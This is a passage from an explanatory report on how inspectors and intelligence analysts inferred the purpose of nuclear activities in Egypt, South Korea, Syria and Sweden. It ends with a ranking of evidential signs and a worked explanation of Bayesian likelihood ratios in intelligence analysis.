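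The Board treated Egypt similarly in 2005, after inspectors learned that it had failed to declare 67 kilograms of imported uranium tetrafluoride and a series of small irradiation experiments, some of which its scientists had described in publications. Goldschmidt (2009) complained in *The IAEA Reports on Egypt* that the agency later declared the issues "no longer outstanding" although it had not traced some particles of highly enriched uranium. Unlike South Korea, Egypt still had no Additional Protocol in August 2026, according to Carlson (2026).

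### Whose experiment was it?

South Korea's safeguards obligation covered all nuclear material "under its jurisdiction", so failing to report the uranium was a breach regardless of who had approved the experiments or whether a minister knew about it. It is harder to decide whose aim the experiments served.

Scientists who use an institute's equipment with its president's approval are doing the institute's work, whatever their private reasons. Describing them as a few researchers acting on their own therefore understates KAERI's responsibility, at least for the laser experiments. A diplomat quoted in Dawn's *South Korea made near bomb grade uranium* said that KAERI's president had also known about the plutonium work. Showing that the government shared the aim would require more evidence, such as that an official asked for the experiments, that the government knowingly funded them, or that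 a later project used the results.

In November 2004 the IAEA was still asking South Korea whether anyone had used the results of the plutonium experiment. The question was sensible because nobody could recover what the chemists had been thinking twenty years after the experiment, but if another group had taken up their findings, there should have been reports, equipment or people as evidence.

A government may not know what its scientists are doing. Egypt's atomic authority told the IAEA in 2004 that it lacked the power to control all nuclear work in the country. But if ignorance were a complete excuse, a government that wanted to keep a weapons option open could avoid asking. What a government does after it finds out is better evidence of its intent. By its own account, South Korea discovered the laser experiments in June 2004 and reported them in August. In 2006 it established a national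 institute for nuclear control, KINAC.

KAERI continued its project on non-nuclear isotopes and reused some of the dismantled laser equipment in it. The IAEA noted that the new lasers KAERI was developing could also be suitable for enriching uranium.

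## Syria: reading the purpose of a destroyed building

In South Korea, inspectors could take samples and question the scientists. In Syria, they arrived nine months after Israeli aircraft had destroyed the building they wanted to see, and Syrian workers had already cleared away the ruins.

The building stood in a canyon near the Euphrates, in the eastern province of Deir ez-Zor. The IAEA calls the site Dair Alzour, and American officials called it al-Kibar. Israel bombed the building on 6 September 2007 but did not admit this until 2018. On 10 October 2007 Syria blew up what was left, buried it, and put up a light metal building there. Syria told the IAEA that the site had been a conventional military site connected with missiles.

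### Photographs from inside

American officials presented their evidence in the *Background Briefing with Senior U.S. Officials on Syria's Covert Nuclear Reactor* (April 2008). They believed that senior Syrians had been working with North Korean nuclear organisations since about 1997, but for years they did not know on what, or where. In 2005 new information pointed to the Deir ez-Zor region, and analysts searching satellite images found a large building near the river. Nothing about its exterior suggested a reactor, as they could see no heavy electrical supply, cooling system or large ventilation system.

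In the spring of 2007 the United States obtained dozens of photographs taken on the ground during the building's construction. They showed the steel liner of a reactor vessel and a pattern of vertical tubes for control rods and fuel. The pattern resembled the one in North Korea's reactor at Yongbyon, which had made plutonium for that country's weapons. Syria had since hidden the building's outline, which was much like Yongbyon's, with thin outer walls and a false roof.

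The officials would not say who had supplied the photographs. Al Majalla's *Inside Assad's nuclear secrets* (2026) repeats an account that Israeli agents copied them in March 2007 from a computer in Vienna belonging to Ibrahim Othman, the head of Syria's Atomic Energy Commission. If that account is right, the best evidence came from a government with a strong interest in the answer. Some people suspected the same of the documents about Iran.

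These photographs were much easier to check, though. Analysts matched the windows, doors and a ventilation duct to satellite images. In October, Syria's own demolition work exposed heavy concrete inside the building, where a computer model based on the photographs had placed the reactor vessel, the heat-exchanger rooms and a probable pool for spent fuel. A careful forger might have matched the satellite images, but could hardly have arranged for the concrete to match too.

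### Could it have been a missile site?

Amano gave the Board the agency's own assessment on 24 May 2011, in *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in the Syrian Arab Republic* (IAEA, 2011). Inspectors had visited the site only once, in June 2008, and Syria had since refused to discuss it substantively.

Syria's explanation fits more of the evidence than one might expect. An army would hide a missile site from Israel, and might well clear it after an air raid. North Korea had helped Syria with missiles for years, which could also explain the North Korean visitors and cargo. It is harder to explain why the visitors included nuclear staff. According to the American briefing, senior staff from the Yongbyon nuclear complex came several times before construction began in 2001. A photograph taken in Syria shows the head of Yongbyon's fuel factory with Othman.

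The IAEA also judged the building similar in size and layout to the one at Yongbyon, a small reactor that uses graphite to slow the neutrons and gas to carry away the heat, as Nuclear Engineering International explains. A missile workshop can have almost any shape, so it would be an odd coincidence for one to match a known reactor closely, just as it would be for Iraq's tubes to match a rocket in every dimension by chance.

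The water supply is even better evidence. Pipes ran up the canyon from the Euphrates to an underground tank, and a separate pipeline led back to the river. That layout suits a plant that cools itself with river water and then returns it. The American analysts considered an oil-fired power station, which also needs cooling, but found no turbines or fuel storage. They found no pipes for irrigation or water treatment either. After the bombing, Syria began preparing a pipeline from the pumps to a treatment plant a few kilometres away, which would have given the pumps an ordinary use they had previously lacked.

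Inspectors' samples from the site contained a significant number of particles of chemically processed natural uranium. Syria said the particles came from the Israeli bombs, according to World Nuclear News' *IAEA reports Syria over undeclared reactor*. Some munitions contain uranium, but it is normally depleted, and the agency found that the particles' chemical composition did not fit Syria's explanation. Othman rejected this finding in 2009 and denied that anyone had found graphite at the site. The particles are not conclusive by themselves. By the American account, Syria had not yet loaded any fuel, so the uranium must have reached the site another way, perhaps on equipment or clothing, though it is hard to see why a missile site would have any.

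Syria had also bought water pumps and large quantities of graphite and barium sulphate, which can shield against radiation. The Institute for Science and International Security (2009) asked whether these had come through Namchongang, a North Korean trading company that it says helped Syria obtain materials for the reactor. Syria said the graphite was for steelmaking, the barium sulphate for radiotherapy centres and the pumps for water purification. All three are real uses, and in 2008 the IAEA had cautioned that such equipment might not be for a reactor. But none of these uses involves missiles, so they did not help explain the building.

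Syria could have settled much of this by producing plans or records of the missile site or by letting inspectors return, but it did neither. Armies have good reasons to keep missile work secret, but after four years and a threatened referral to the Security Council, Syria's silence had become stronger evidence against its account.

### What "very likely" covered

Amano concluded that the building was "very likely" a nuclear reactor that Syria should have declared, and called this the agency's "best assessment" (Nuclear Engineering International). He did not claim certainty because inspectors had never seen the building standing, and much of their information came from other governments.

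The conclusion was about what the building was. The agency did not need to establish Syria's motive to prove a breach, because Syria had to declare any reactor it was building, whether for weapons, electricity or teaching students.

Most opinions about the reactor's purpose came from American officials, who worked by elimination. A reactor of this type is well suited to producing plutonium and runs on natural uranium, so its owner needs no enrichment plant. The Syrian reactor had no power lines or switching equipment, so the officials ruled out electricity generation. They also thought it less suitable for research than Syria's existing facilities, although the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Shares Information on NK-Syrian Nuclear Ties* pointed out that they gave few details. Syria's declared research reactor was a Chinese one of only 30 kilowatts, so scientists might reasonably have wanted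 something larger, but they would not normally have hidden it under a false roof in the desert.

The US government also set up "red teams", groups whose job was to find another explanation for the building. Robert Gates, then defence secretary, recalled that nobody could find "an alternative to this being a nuclear reactor" (Council on Foreign Relations' *Red Teaming Nuclear Intelligence*). However, the teams were testing what the building was, and they found no sign of work on a weapon.

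Secrecy is the weakest evidence that the reactor was meant for weapons. Israel had bombed Iraq's reactor in 1981 even though it was declared and under safeguards, so Syria might have hidden even a peaceful one. Iraq had also shown that governments conceal things for many reasons. But fear of an Israeli attack does not explain why the Syrian reactor had no power lines.

### Four judgements and two missing plants

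The American officials gave a separate confidence level for each step of their argument. At the time of the strike, they had high confidence that the building was a reactor and that Syria and North Korea were cooperating on nuclear matters. They had medium confidence that North Koreans were helping to build this reactor, but only low confidence that it was part of a weapons programme.

The officials said they believed the reactor was part of a weapons programme, though many people took "low confidence" to mean that they doubted it. One explained that the rating showed how much evidence supported a judgement, not how sure they were of it. Michael Hayden, then director of the CIA, later wrote that he had told President Bush outright that the reactor was part of a weapons programme. In *The intelligence system got it right on Syria* (Bangor Daily News, 2011), he reasoned that Syria would not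 have taken such a risk for anything less, and that the CIA could think of no other use. The rating was low because nobody had found a reprocessing plant to separate the plutonium, or any work on a warhead. Nor had anyone found a plant to make the fuel.

The White House's *Statement by the Press Secretary* (2008) was less careful. It said there was "good reason to believe" that the reactor was not for peaceful purposes, and gave no confidence level. Jeffrey Lewis went further on Arms Control Wonk (2011). He thought the way Syria was building the reactor was consistent only with a weapons programme.

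The lack of a fuel plant could not help anyone choose between a peaceful purpose and a military one, because any reactor needs fuel. It meant either that Syria expected fuel from abroad or that the analysts had missed something large. A reporter at the 2008 briefing asked where the uranium was to come from, and the officials had no answer they could share.

The reprocessing plant is more relevant to purpose, and one official agreed that the project "makes no sense without that". But a reactor has to run for some time before there is spent fuel to reprocess, so a weapons programme could easily have left the plant until later. Its absence in 2007 was only weak evidence for a peaceful purpose.

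Another country might also have intended to separate the plutonium. The American officials considered whether North Korea was using Syria to make plutonium for itself, and decided it probably was not. Al Majalla cites an Israeli adviser who claimed in 2008 that Iran was to receive a share of the plutonium, a claim the Bush administration did not endorse. If either idea were right, the reactor would have served a weapons programme without Syria needing a separation plant.

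### Thirteen years without answers

On 9 June 2011 the Board found Syria in non-compliance by 17 votes to six, with 11 abstentions, and reported it to the Security Council. Russia and China voted against, and the Council took no action. According to the agency's announcement, reposted by Kearney (2011) in *IAEA Board of Governors Conclude June Meeting*, the breach was Syria's failure to declare the reactor and provide its design.

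Syria was by then sliding into civil war, and the investigation stalled. The unfinished work included three other sites that the agency had asked to visit in 2008. Satellite images showed that Syria had landscaped them and removed large containers shortly after the request, much as Iran later did building work at Parchin. According to the Arms Control Association, a senior UN official said in November 2008 that the agency had no information linking any of the sites to fuel production or reprocessing.

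The first progress came in 2024, when Bashar al-Assad's government, still in power, let inspectors take samples at three places allegedly connected with the reactor, apparently the same three. After Assad fell, the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Confirms Uranium Samples From Syria* (2025) reported that the samples from one of them contained a significant number of processed natural uranium particles. Some were consistent with converting uranium ore concentrate into uranium oxide, an early step towards fuel. Nobody had bombed this site in 2007, so the finding made it less likely that the uranium at Dair Alzour had come from a bomb.

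### What the new government found

Rebels overthrew Assad in December 2024, and the new government promised inspectors unrestricted access. On 17 July 2026 it told the agency about a site it had discovered outside Damascus. Rafael Grossi and his inspectors visited in August and found about 73 tonnes of natural uranium metal. Grossi told reporters that they had to "tear down walls" and squeeze through narrow passages to reach it (Liechtenstein (2026), in *Assad-era Syrian reactor was configured for nuclear weapons, IAEA chief says*). At Dair Alzour, excavators were digging up the part of the cooling system that Syria had left in the ground.

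The table sets the pieces that outsiders had by 2011 beside what the IAEA reported in September 2026.

| Part of the programme | Known by 2011 | Found by September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Cooling system | Pipes and a pump house in images | Buried equipment "consistent with" a reactor |
| Graphite | Records of purchases | Large quantities in storage |
| Fuel | None | 55 tonnes of uranium metal in fuel rods, and about 18 tonnes of scrap and waste |
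| Fuel plant | None | The fuel was made in Syria |
| Plutonium separation | None | One site linked to "planned reprocessing activities"; no working plant |
| Warhead design | None | None reported |

*U.N. report finds Syria was building a nuclear reactor in Deir el-Zour* (Associated Press, 2026) describes the three related sites, and *UN inspectors visit undeclared Syrian nuclear sites for first time* (Axios, 2026) describes the graphite. Inspectors found no nuclear material or equipment at two other places, but they were still waiting for results from the samples (Zappei, 2026, *Syria site infrastructure 'consistent with nuclear reactor'*).

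The fuel rules out what was left of the missile explanation. Yongbyon's reactor holds about 50 tonnes of uranium metal, so Syria had roughly enough to fill a reactor of that type once, and it had no other reactor that could have used the fuel. The new government could not have manufactured tonnes of clad fuel rods as false evidence, though it does have reasons to expose Assad's secrets, including a wish for good relations abroad.

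The 2011 judgement has therefore held. Press accounts differ on whether the agency's confidential report goes beyond the 2011 wording. Murphy (2026), in *IAEA board draws a line under past Syrian nuclear activities*, says it repeats "very likely", but the same report lists a "nuclear reactor under construction" among what Syria should have declared. On 9 September the Board agreed by consensus that Syria was no longer in non-compliance. It also encouraged further digging at Dair Alzour and asked Grossi to report the results (QNA's *IAEA Board Ends Syria's "Non-Compliance" Case*).

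### The question that stayed open

The American judgement about weapons looks better supported than it did in 2008, because the fuel plant existed and Syria apparently planned to reprocess. Reprocessing alone does not prove a weapons aim, since Britain routinely reprocessed metal fuel from its gas-cooled power stations, partly because such fuel corrodes in storage. But Syria had no nuclear power station producing spent fuel, and it had hidden the whole chain.

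Grossi has described the reactor as "very efficient" at producing material for weapons and "almost completed", but said in the same remarks that the former government's intentions "cannot be judged" (Murphy (2026), in *Syrian nuclear reactor could have been useful for weapons, IAEA chief says*). He was bolder in 2025, when he told the Associated Press that the agency thought some of Syria's activities were "probably related to nuclear weapons". The two statements are compatible if "related" refers to what the equipment could be used for. Kelsey Davenport of the Arms Control Association went further, writing that the newly declared site was likely part of an illicit weapons programme (Davenport (2026), in *Syria Declares Newly Discovered Nuclear Materials to IAEA*).

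Inspectors now have the uranium, access to the sites and the government's cooperation, but they may never learn what Assad had decided. A former director of the Syrian research centre involved told the broadcaster Al Sharq that staff went to the reactor for particular tasks and knew nothing outside their own specialities. An Israeli sniper killed Mohammed Suleiman, Assad's adviser on strategic weapons, in August 2008. Israeli accounts say Suleiman ran the project outside the regular defence establishment and sent his orders on paper by motorcycle courier.

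## Sweden: weapons research carried on as defence research

Sweden, unlike Syria, left a large archive of its nuclear weapons work, and historians have been able to read much of it since the 1990s. The archive documents the government's attempt to divide one body of research by purpose. From 1958, Swedish defence scientists could study how to protect the country against nuclear weapons, but not do research aimed at designing them.

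Most of this work took place at the National Defence Research Institute (FOA in Swedish). Eleven days after the bombing of Hiroshima, the armed forces asked FOA what was known about the new weapon. They wanted to know how Sweden could survive an attack and whether it could make a bomb. According to the historian Thomas Jonter's *Sweden and the Bomb* (2001), FOA's head of physics, Torsten Magnusson, was already distinguishing protection research from design research by December 1945. The distinction had no legal force for more than twelve years, and FOA did both kinds of research. In 1955 FOA concluded that Sweden could make a weapon if it had the plutonium.

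The supreme commander of the armed forces publicly called for Swedish nuclear weapons in 1954, and the governing Social Democrats were divided. Prime Minister Tage Erlander had favoured the weapon but began to have doubts in 1957 and looked for a way to postpone the decision.

### Two programmes dated the same day

On 4 July 1958 FOA completed two research plans, one for parliament to choose if it wanted a bomb and one if it did not. The "device programme" would employ 395 people, cost about 120 million kronor and produce a prototype in 1966. The "protection programme" would employ 283 people and cost about 100 million. Both included making plutonium, but the protection programme did not need it to be weapons-grade, or rich enough in the right isotope for a good bomb. Anyone who saw only the total costs would have struggled to tell which programme parliament had chosen.

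Parliament chose protection research that month. The government's bill ruled out research "aimed directly at the design of atomic weapons" unless parliament decided otherwise. But the government wanted "freedom of action", so that Sweden would lose little time if it later decided to build a weapon. FOA therefore had to prepare the information needed to decide whether to manufacture weapons, but could not research their manufacture.

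### Why protection requires some knowledge of design

Some protection research has nothing to do with how a bomb works. FOA and its partners studied how to clean up radioactive dust and how fallout would affect farming. In 1956 and 1957, before the rule existed, researchers also set off conventional charges of up to 36 tons to study blast. The distance at which a blast has a given strength grows with the cube root of the explosion's energy, so the blast from a 20-kiloton bomb, which releases over 500 times as much energy as the largest charge, would have the same strength about eight times as far away.

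Planners also need to know what kind of weapon to expect. An army spreads out its tanks differently if the enemy can fire nuclear shells from ordinary guns than if he can only drop large bombs from aircraft. Whether he can fire such shells depends on how small a working device can be, and somebody has to calculate that from possible designs. FOA analysed various designs for this reason, and by the mid-1960s the work included making and testing conventional explosive charges. The results would have been equally useful for a Swedish weapon. AI safety research and AI capabilities research overlap in the same way.

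The head of the army asked FOA for the smallest possible diameter of a nuclear shell, which he would have wanted to know whether he expected to fire such shells or be hit by them. FOA's help to the aircraft maker Saab is harder to call protective, because FOA supplied the outside dimensions of a nuclear device that Saab planned to use in studying a ground-launched missile for Sweden's own forces.

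In September 1959 FOA asked AB Atomenergi, the mostly state-owned company that ran the civilian nuclear programme, to study the production of weapons-grade plutonium. The company was to assume that it would use Swedish uranium and heavy water free of foreign inspection. Heavy water slows neutrons, which lets a reactor run on unenriched uranium. Jonter accepts that defenders need to understand the properties of such plutonium, but doubts that they need to know what it would cost to make in Sweden. The inspection condition is even stronger evidence of a weapons aim, because the damage from a Soviet bomb would not depend on whether Sweden's heavy water was inspected.

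### How the permitted category grew

FOA considered the 1958 rule too narrow. In December 1959 a committee of the Social Democratic party, which included supporters and opponents of the bomb, agreed that nobody could draw a precise line between protection and design. It recommended a broader definition of protection research and proposed that the government set the limits and decide doubtful cases. The broader definition still excluded research aimed directly at manufacture.

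The government followed this advice only partly. FOA asked for 5.6 million kronor to gather information for designing a weapon, and the defence minister, Sven Andersson, refused in the 1960 budget bill. In the same bill he called the existing definition too narrow and promised to extend it. The new instructions let FOA study the effects of nuclear weapons and the conditions for using them in combat. They prohibited research aimed at "basic technical and economic information for the manufacture and testing" of such weapons.

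That spring and summer, Atomenergi gave FOA its studies of plutonium production, which included detailed costs and staffing for a factory. Jonter concludes that FOA had gone beyond its instructions.

The supreme commander could also get around the instructions, which bound FOA but not him, by setting up his own study groups and asking FOA's scientists to help them. In February 1962 one such group produced the most thorough study so far. It estimated that a force of 100 tactical weapons would cost between 1.1 and 2 billion kronor, depending on the reactor and on whether aircraft, missiles or submarines would carry them. It recommended that Sweden acquire the capability step by step and remove the limits on research as it did so. The group wrote that scientists urgently needed to study "pure design details" and could do so only partly under the protection programme.

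From the budget year 1962/63, FOA's instructions no longer included the ban on research for manufacture. Jonter suspects that ministers needed the research for an informed decision but did not want to ask parliament to widen it while opposition to the bomb was growing. If so, they left out the ban to widen the permitted research without asking parliament.

### What the research produced

By the mid-1960s FOA was making plutonium metal about a gram at a time and had designed a miniature neutron source. It had also summarised the basic design and operation of nuclear explosives. Over the years it used about 0.7 kilograms of plutonium, much of it borrowed from another European country.

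Estimates of how close this brought Sweden to a weapon vary widely. The journalist Christer Larsson, who investigated the programme in the 1980s, thought Sweden was six months from a weapon in 1965. Jonter calls that too short because Sweden had no reprocessing plant and not enough uninspected heavy water, but he thinks it could probably have made a first weapon within two years. Even two years looks optimistic. A military working party had estimated in 1961 that the reprocessing plant alone would take four years, and in 1965 the armed forces expected five and a half years between a decision and production. FOA had learned much of what it needed to design a bomb, but Sweden had not built the industry to make one.

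### A cover, or an open option?

Larsson published his findings in the magazine *Ny Teknik* in 1985 and 1986. He argued that a few ministers, officers and scientists had run a weapons programme under the false label of protection research, and had hidden it from the public, parliament and even part of the government.

The government asked Olof Forssberg, the defence ministry's chief lawyer, to investigate. Forssberg had full access to FOA's archive and reported in 1987 that the institute had always obeyed its instructions. He concluded that parliament had banned only research aimed directly at weapons design, not all research that might be useful for it. In his view, FOA's main motive was protection, and until 1968 an important secondary motive was to preserve Sweden's freedom to make its own weapons.

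Jonter agrees with Forssberg about what parliament had decided. He adds that a parliamentary committee was entitled to see the secret information, although most members of parliament never looked into it. But he finds that Forssberg never explained how the plutonium studies fitted the 1960 instructions. Jonter considers two possible defences, that FOA was merely passing on a request from the supreme commander and that "research" differed from gathering "information", and replies that they would make the rule pointless. Anders Fröman, a former FOA scientist who helped Jonter declassify the papers, disagreed with his analysis of protection research.

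Jonter is harsher in the later *Getting rid of the Swedish bomb* (2019), where he writes that protection research served in practice as "a cover" for technical preparations. But he also describes Erlander's policy as a real postponement, which gave opponents of the bomb time to organise while its supporters kept preparing.

The two readings are compatible, because a government can conceal how far it has gone in keeping an option open. There is little sign that the Swedish government was also concealing a decision to build a weapon. It refused FOA's request for design money in 1960 and a similar one in 1966, which would be odd if ministers had secretly decided to build one. In 1961 Prime Minister Erlander told his foreign minister that nuclear weapons would make Sweden more vulnerable, but the research went on for years afterwards, so its continuation is weak evidence of what Erlander wanted.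 The supreme commander, who commissioned much of the research, had wanted the bomb.

Sweden was hedging, and the record of who wanted what is unusually good. Jonter concluded in 2001 that Sweden never had a nuclear weapons programme, but only because his definition requires a political decision to start one. FOA, the Swedish defence research institute, had staff, money and assignments from the military command, much like the organised effort the IAEA later found in Iran.

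### Reactors for power and plutonium

In December 1945 FOA's head of chemistry, Gustaf Ljunggren, proposed that Sweden build power reactors and obtain plutonium as a by-product, reversing the American path from a weapons programme to civilian nuclear energy. Under a 1949 agreement, FOA took charge of weapons research and Atomenergi of reactors and materials. Sigvard Eklund, Atomenergi's head of research, wrote FOA's 1953 study of how to make a Swedish bomb and later directed the IAEA for twenty years.

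Atomenergi chose heavy-water reactors fuelled with natural uranium. Sweden had large deposits of low-grade uranium and could not count on buying enriched fuel abroad, so the choice made sense even if the country wanted only electricity. *Nuclear weapons research in Sweden* (Jonter, 2002) explains that the choice also kept the weapons option open, because operators could obtain weapons-grade plutonium by changing the fuel often. The 1961 working party calculated that the Ågesta reactor, which was to heat a Stockholm suburb, could supply two weapons a year if its operators changed the fuel twice as often as normal. They would also have had to replace its American heavy water.

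Cheap American fuel undermined this plan. The United States cut the price of enriched uranium in the late 1950s and sold it only to countries that promised not to use it for weapons. A Swedish study in 1959 found that domestic uranium would cost about 70% more than American uranium (Jonter, 2010, *The Swedish Plans to Acquire Nuclear Weapons, 1945–1968*). Planners came to expect that the next reactor, at Marviken, would run on American fuel under American inspection, which ruled it out as a source of plutonium for weapons. The reactor never went into operation. By 1965 the civilian programme no longer took military needs into account.

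### What an outsider could have seen

A foreign government could have learned a good deal without spies, because Sweden debated the bomb in public.

| Evidence | Open at the time | Only in internal papers |
|---|---|---|
| Budgets | FOA's 1960 request for design money and the minister's refusal | How close the two 1958 programmes were in cost |
| Staff | Requests for new posts in budget bills | Nuclear weapons work made up 26.5% of FOA's research in 1965/66 |
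| Publications | The supreme commander's call for a bomb; the party committee's admission that it could not draw a clear line | Five major studies of how to make a weapon |
| Reactors | Natural uranium and heavy water, despite cheaper foreign fuel | Plans for faster fuel changes and uninspected heavy water |

In a conversation recorded in January 1963, Glenn Seaborg, head of the US Atomic Energy Commission, told the FOA chemist Jan Rydberg that Sweden's choice of reactors was hard to understand when American enriched uranium was so cheap. He asked whether Sweden was planning nuclear weapons. Rydberg said there was no such programme, but that protection research would be of practical value if Sweden ever decided to have one. His answer was fairly candid. Seaborg's suspicion was reasonable, but the reactors alone were weak evidence, since Sweden had already invested heavily in them and wanted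 to be self-sufficient in fuel.

Outsiders could also estimate Sweden's capability quite well. The political scientist Stephen Meyer concluded from a dissertation based on open sources that Sweden was able to start a weapons programme by 1957. Jonter, using the archives, prefers 1955, but that date is uncertain because it depends on an optimistic reading of FOA's 1955 timetable. The archives added much more about purpose than about capability, especially in the plutonium studies and the work on Swedish missiles.

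### How the work ended

In 1965 the military leadership wanted to stockpile heavy water and uranium and begin detailed planning, because the existing freedom of action had become too vague to be useful. The government refused in its 1966 budget. It gave FOA half of the 6 million kronor FOA had requested, and only for other kinds of defence research. Jonter regards this refusal as the practical end of the weapons plans. By then public support for a Swedish bomb had fallen from 40% in 1957 to 17%. The army and navy feared that the air force would receive most of the nuclear money, and even some air force officers worried about losing a new fighter aircraft.

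Sweden signed the NPT on 19 August 1968 and ratified it in January 1970. FOA dropped the design work but continued protection research and expanded its studies of blast and heat. The name and some of the research stayed the same, so the changes in people and equipment are better evidence that the weapons work had stopped. FOA moved staff into materials research, shut down its plutonium experiments and finished decontaminating the laboratories by 1972. Many of its nuclear scientists later worked on disarmament.

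Small amounts of nuclear material remained for years, including two grams of plutonium that FOA, the defence institute, kept until 1986. Atomenergi had also held plutonium. In 2012 the United States finished removing more than three kilograms left over from Swedish research, according to NNSA, the American nuclear security agency. That was over four times as much as FOA had ever used, so an inspector who looked only at FOA would have missed most of the plutonium in the country.

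### Reconstructing the history

The background papers to Forssberg's inquiry stayed secret until 1995. When Sweden signed the Additional Protocol in 1998, its nuclear inspectorate commissioned Jonter to write the history. The protocol does not require countries to account for past weapons research, but the inspectorate wanted to show the IAEA that Sweden's had ended. Jonter searched the archives of FOA and Atomenergi, interviewed retired scientists and compared the papers with registers of nuclear material. *Making a Historical Survey of a State's Nuclear Ambitions* (Jonter, 2003) describes how the IAEA adopted the project in 2000 to make Sweden's past more transparent, and how Finland and the three Baltic states began similar surveys.

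The inspectorate had an interest in a reassuring answer, though it also published the finding that FOA had exceeded its instructions. The record also has gaps. Some papers remain secret because they could help others make weapons, and nobody kept detailed records of nuclear material before 1956. Jonter found no document explaining why the government dropped the ban from FOA's instructions in 1962.

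## Which signs separated weapons work from civilian work

Sweden's archives give an unusually clear record of what its government wanted. Investigators could search Iraq after 2003, and Syria has opened its hidden sites since 2024, but Iran and South Korea have revealed much less. The table compares the main judgements about the five countries with what came out later. A miss is a weapons programme that outsiders overlooked, and a false alarm is a report of one that did not exist.

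| Case | Signs at the time | Judgement | Learned later | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iraq before 1991 | Declared fuel in order; no weapons organisation detected | No bomb expected until the late 1990s | Several thousand people were working on enrichment and a weapon | Miss |
| Iraq, 2002 | Aluminium tubes, magnets, secrecy, letters from Niger | Most US agencies: Iraq is rebuilding its programme | The programme had ended in 1991 | False alarm |
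| Iraq, 2003 | Rocket records, factory visits, 218 inspections | IAEA: no sign of a revival | The same | None |
| Iran's work up to 2003 | Documents, a chain of command, explosives research | IAEA: an organised effort that did not get beyond studies | A seized archive and uranium traces suggest it went further | Extent probably underestimated |
| Iran, early 2025 | Uranium enriched to 60%, obstruction | IAEA and US intelligence: no evidence of an active programme | Not yet known | Cannot be scored |
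| South Korea, 2004 | Small hidden experiments, years of denial | IAEA Board: serious concern, no finding of non-compliance | Inspectors found nothing further | None known |
| Syria, 2008–2011 | Photographs, cooling pipes, North Korean visitors | A reactor, very likely; US officials suspected a weapons aim | Fuel rods and plans for reprocessing | None about the reactor; purpose unproved |
| Sweden, 1960s | Choice of reactors, public debate, protection research | No formal judgement; a senior US official was suspicious | The government was keeping its option open | None to score |

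Both clear errors concern Iraq, and analysts raised the false alarm of 2002 partly because they feared another miss. But a wrong answer does not always mean a bad estimate. Wolf's *Absent Weapons Don't Imply Faulty Intelligence* supposes that the odds that Iraq had banned weapons were five to one, in which case a good analyst would still be wrong one time in six. This is a fair defence of the estimate as a whole, but it doesn't excuse the judgement about the tubes, because the Energy Department had already identified the rocket they fitted.

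### Ranking the signs

A useful sign turns up often in weapons programmes and seldom anywhere else. Research that is useful only for building weapons meets that standard best. In September 1991, inspectors in Baghdad seized papers describing weapons work, after which Iraq conceded that it had built the Al-Atheer complex for its weapons programme. In Iran, the clearest example was the modelling of a nuclear explosion. Some research that seems to belong in this category has other uses, however. Swedish scientists, for example, had defensive reasons to study bomb designs, but not to study plutonium production free of foreign inspection.

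The next sign is an organisational link between material and weapon work. Iraq put its enrichment and weapon-design groups into one secret project, and the disputed Iranian documents included a letter from the uranium project to the missile project. Nobody found a comparable link in South Korea. Outsiders usually learn of such links from documents or informants and can get the details wrong, as American analysts did about the staff of Iraq's magnet factory.

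Purchases that fit together are good evidence only if they fit one design much better than the alternatives. Syria's building, water pipes and graphite suited a reactor and made little sense for a missile site. Iran's cameras, switches and detonators would all suit an ordinary explosives laboratory. Iraq's tubes closely fit a rocket, which counted against a nuclear purpose, but analysts had to know about the rocket to see this.

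A false explanation shows that somebody is hiding something, but not what. Iran's list of accidents did not match the dates of its detonator work, and Syria's account of the uranium particles did not match their chemistry. But an Iraqi purchasing agent also lied about the tubes, and they were for rockets. Investigators can learn more from an explanation that passes a difficult check, as Iraq's account of its rockets did.

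Concealment was a poor guide because it occurred in all five countries, including Iraq when it had no programme. Observers can also disagree about whether it occurred. The CIA saw middlemen and secrecy in Iraq's tube orders. In a dissent reproduced by the Carnegie Endowment, the State Department's intelligence bureau instead noted an "atypical lack of attention to operational security" and took it as evidence that the tubes were *not* for a nuclear programme.

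Single purchases are the weakest sign for separating weapons work from civilian work. Yet in 2001, according to the Institute for Science and International Security (2003), the United States told China that it was prepared to take military action to stop one such purchase, a shipment of tubes, from reaching Iraq.

Five countries are enough to separate the signs at the top of this list from those at the bottom, but not to rank the ones in the middle. One more case could easily rank failed explanations above purchases that fit together. The evidence for organisational links also depends heavily on South Korea, the only one of the five where investigators looked closely at recent nuclear work and found no sign of a weapons project behind it. A larger problem is that all five countries attracted suspicion. Many others must have bought fast cameras or given inspectors a confused answer without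 anyone writing a report. Until those cases are counted, we can't know how common each sign is among innocent countries.

### Counting each piece of evidence once

A sign's likelihood ratio is the chance of seeing it if there is a weapons programme, divided by the chance of seeing it if there isn't. The ratio measures how well the sign distinguishes the two cases. An analyst multiplies the odds of a weapons programme by this ratio, so a sign with a ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged, however sinister it looks.

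The CIA once tested this method on its own analysts. Zlotnick's *Bayes' Theorem for Intelligence Analysis* describes how a machine kept the running odds while the analysts judged only the likelihood ratio for each new piece of evidence. They did this by assuming each hypothesis in turn and estimating how likely the evidence would then be. This spared them from defending their earlier conclusions whenever new evidence arrived.

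The following example is invented. Suppose an analyst gives a country a 10% chance of having a weapons programme, which is odds of 1 to 9. Five signs then appear, each three times likelier if there is a programme. If the signs are independent:

1/9 × 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 243/9 = 27

Odds of 27 to 1 are a probability of about 96%. Now suppose that all five signs came from one informant, who either knows the programme well or made everything up. The five together may then be worth no more than one sign:

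1/9 × 3 = 1/3

Odds of 1 to 3 are a probability of 25%. The analyst has the same five reports in both cases. The probability would be 50% with two independent signs, 75% with three and 90% with four.

This helps to explain why the argument about Iran lasted so long. The IAEA did not show how many of the governments that gave it information had collected it independently. In 2011, a reader who counted each government as a separate source could be nearly certain of a weapons programme, while one who suspected that most of the material came from a single intelligence service could reasonably remain doubtful, even if they agreed about what every page meant. More pages from the same source would have done little to settle the disagreement.

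The uranium particles that inspectors found from 2019 onwards helped because the inspectors collected them themselves. If five reports from one informant tend to be true or false together, confirming one makes the other four more believable. In the same way, the particles strengthened the parts of the Israeli archive that nobody could check by sampling, though they could not show that every document was genuine.

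Older evidence of intent is also a weaker guide to what a government wants now because, as Zlotnick points out, governments reconsider their decisions. Proof that Iran planned a bomb in 2002, for example, is much weaker evidence of what it wanted in 2025.

### When the starting belief is used twice

Analysts went wrong on Iraq partly because they counted its record more than once. The record gave them good reason to start with higher odds of a weapons program than they would for most countries, but they used it again when they judged each new piece of evidence.

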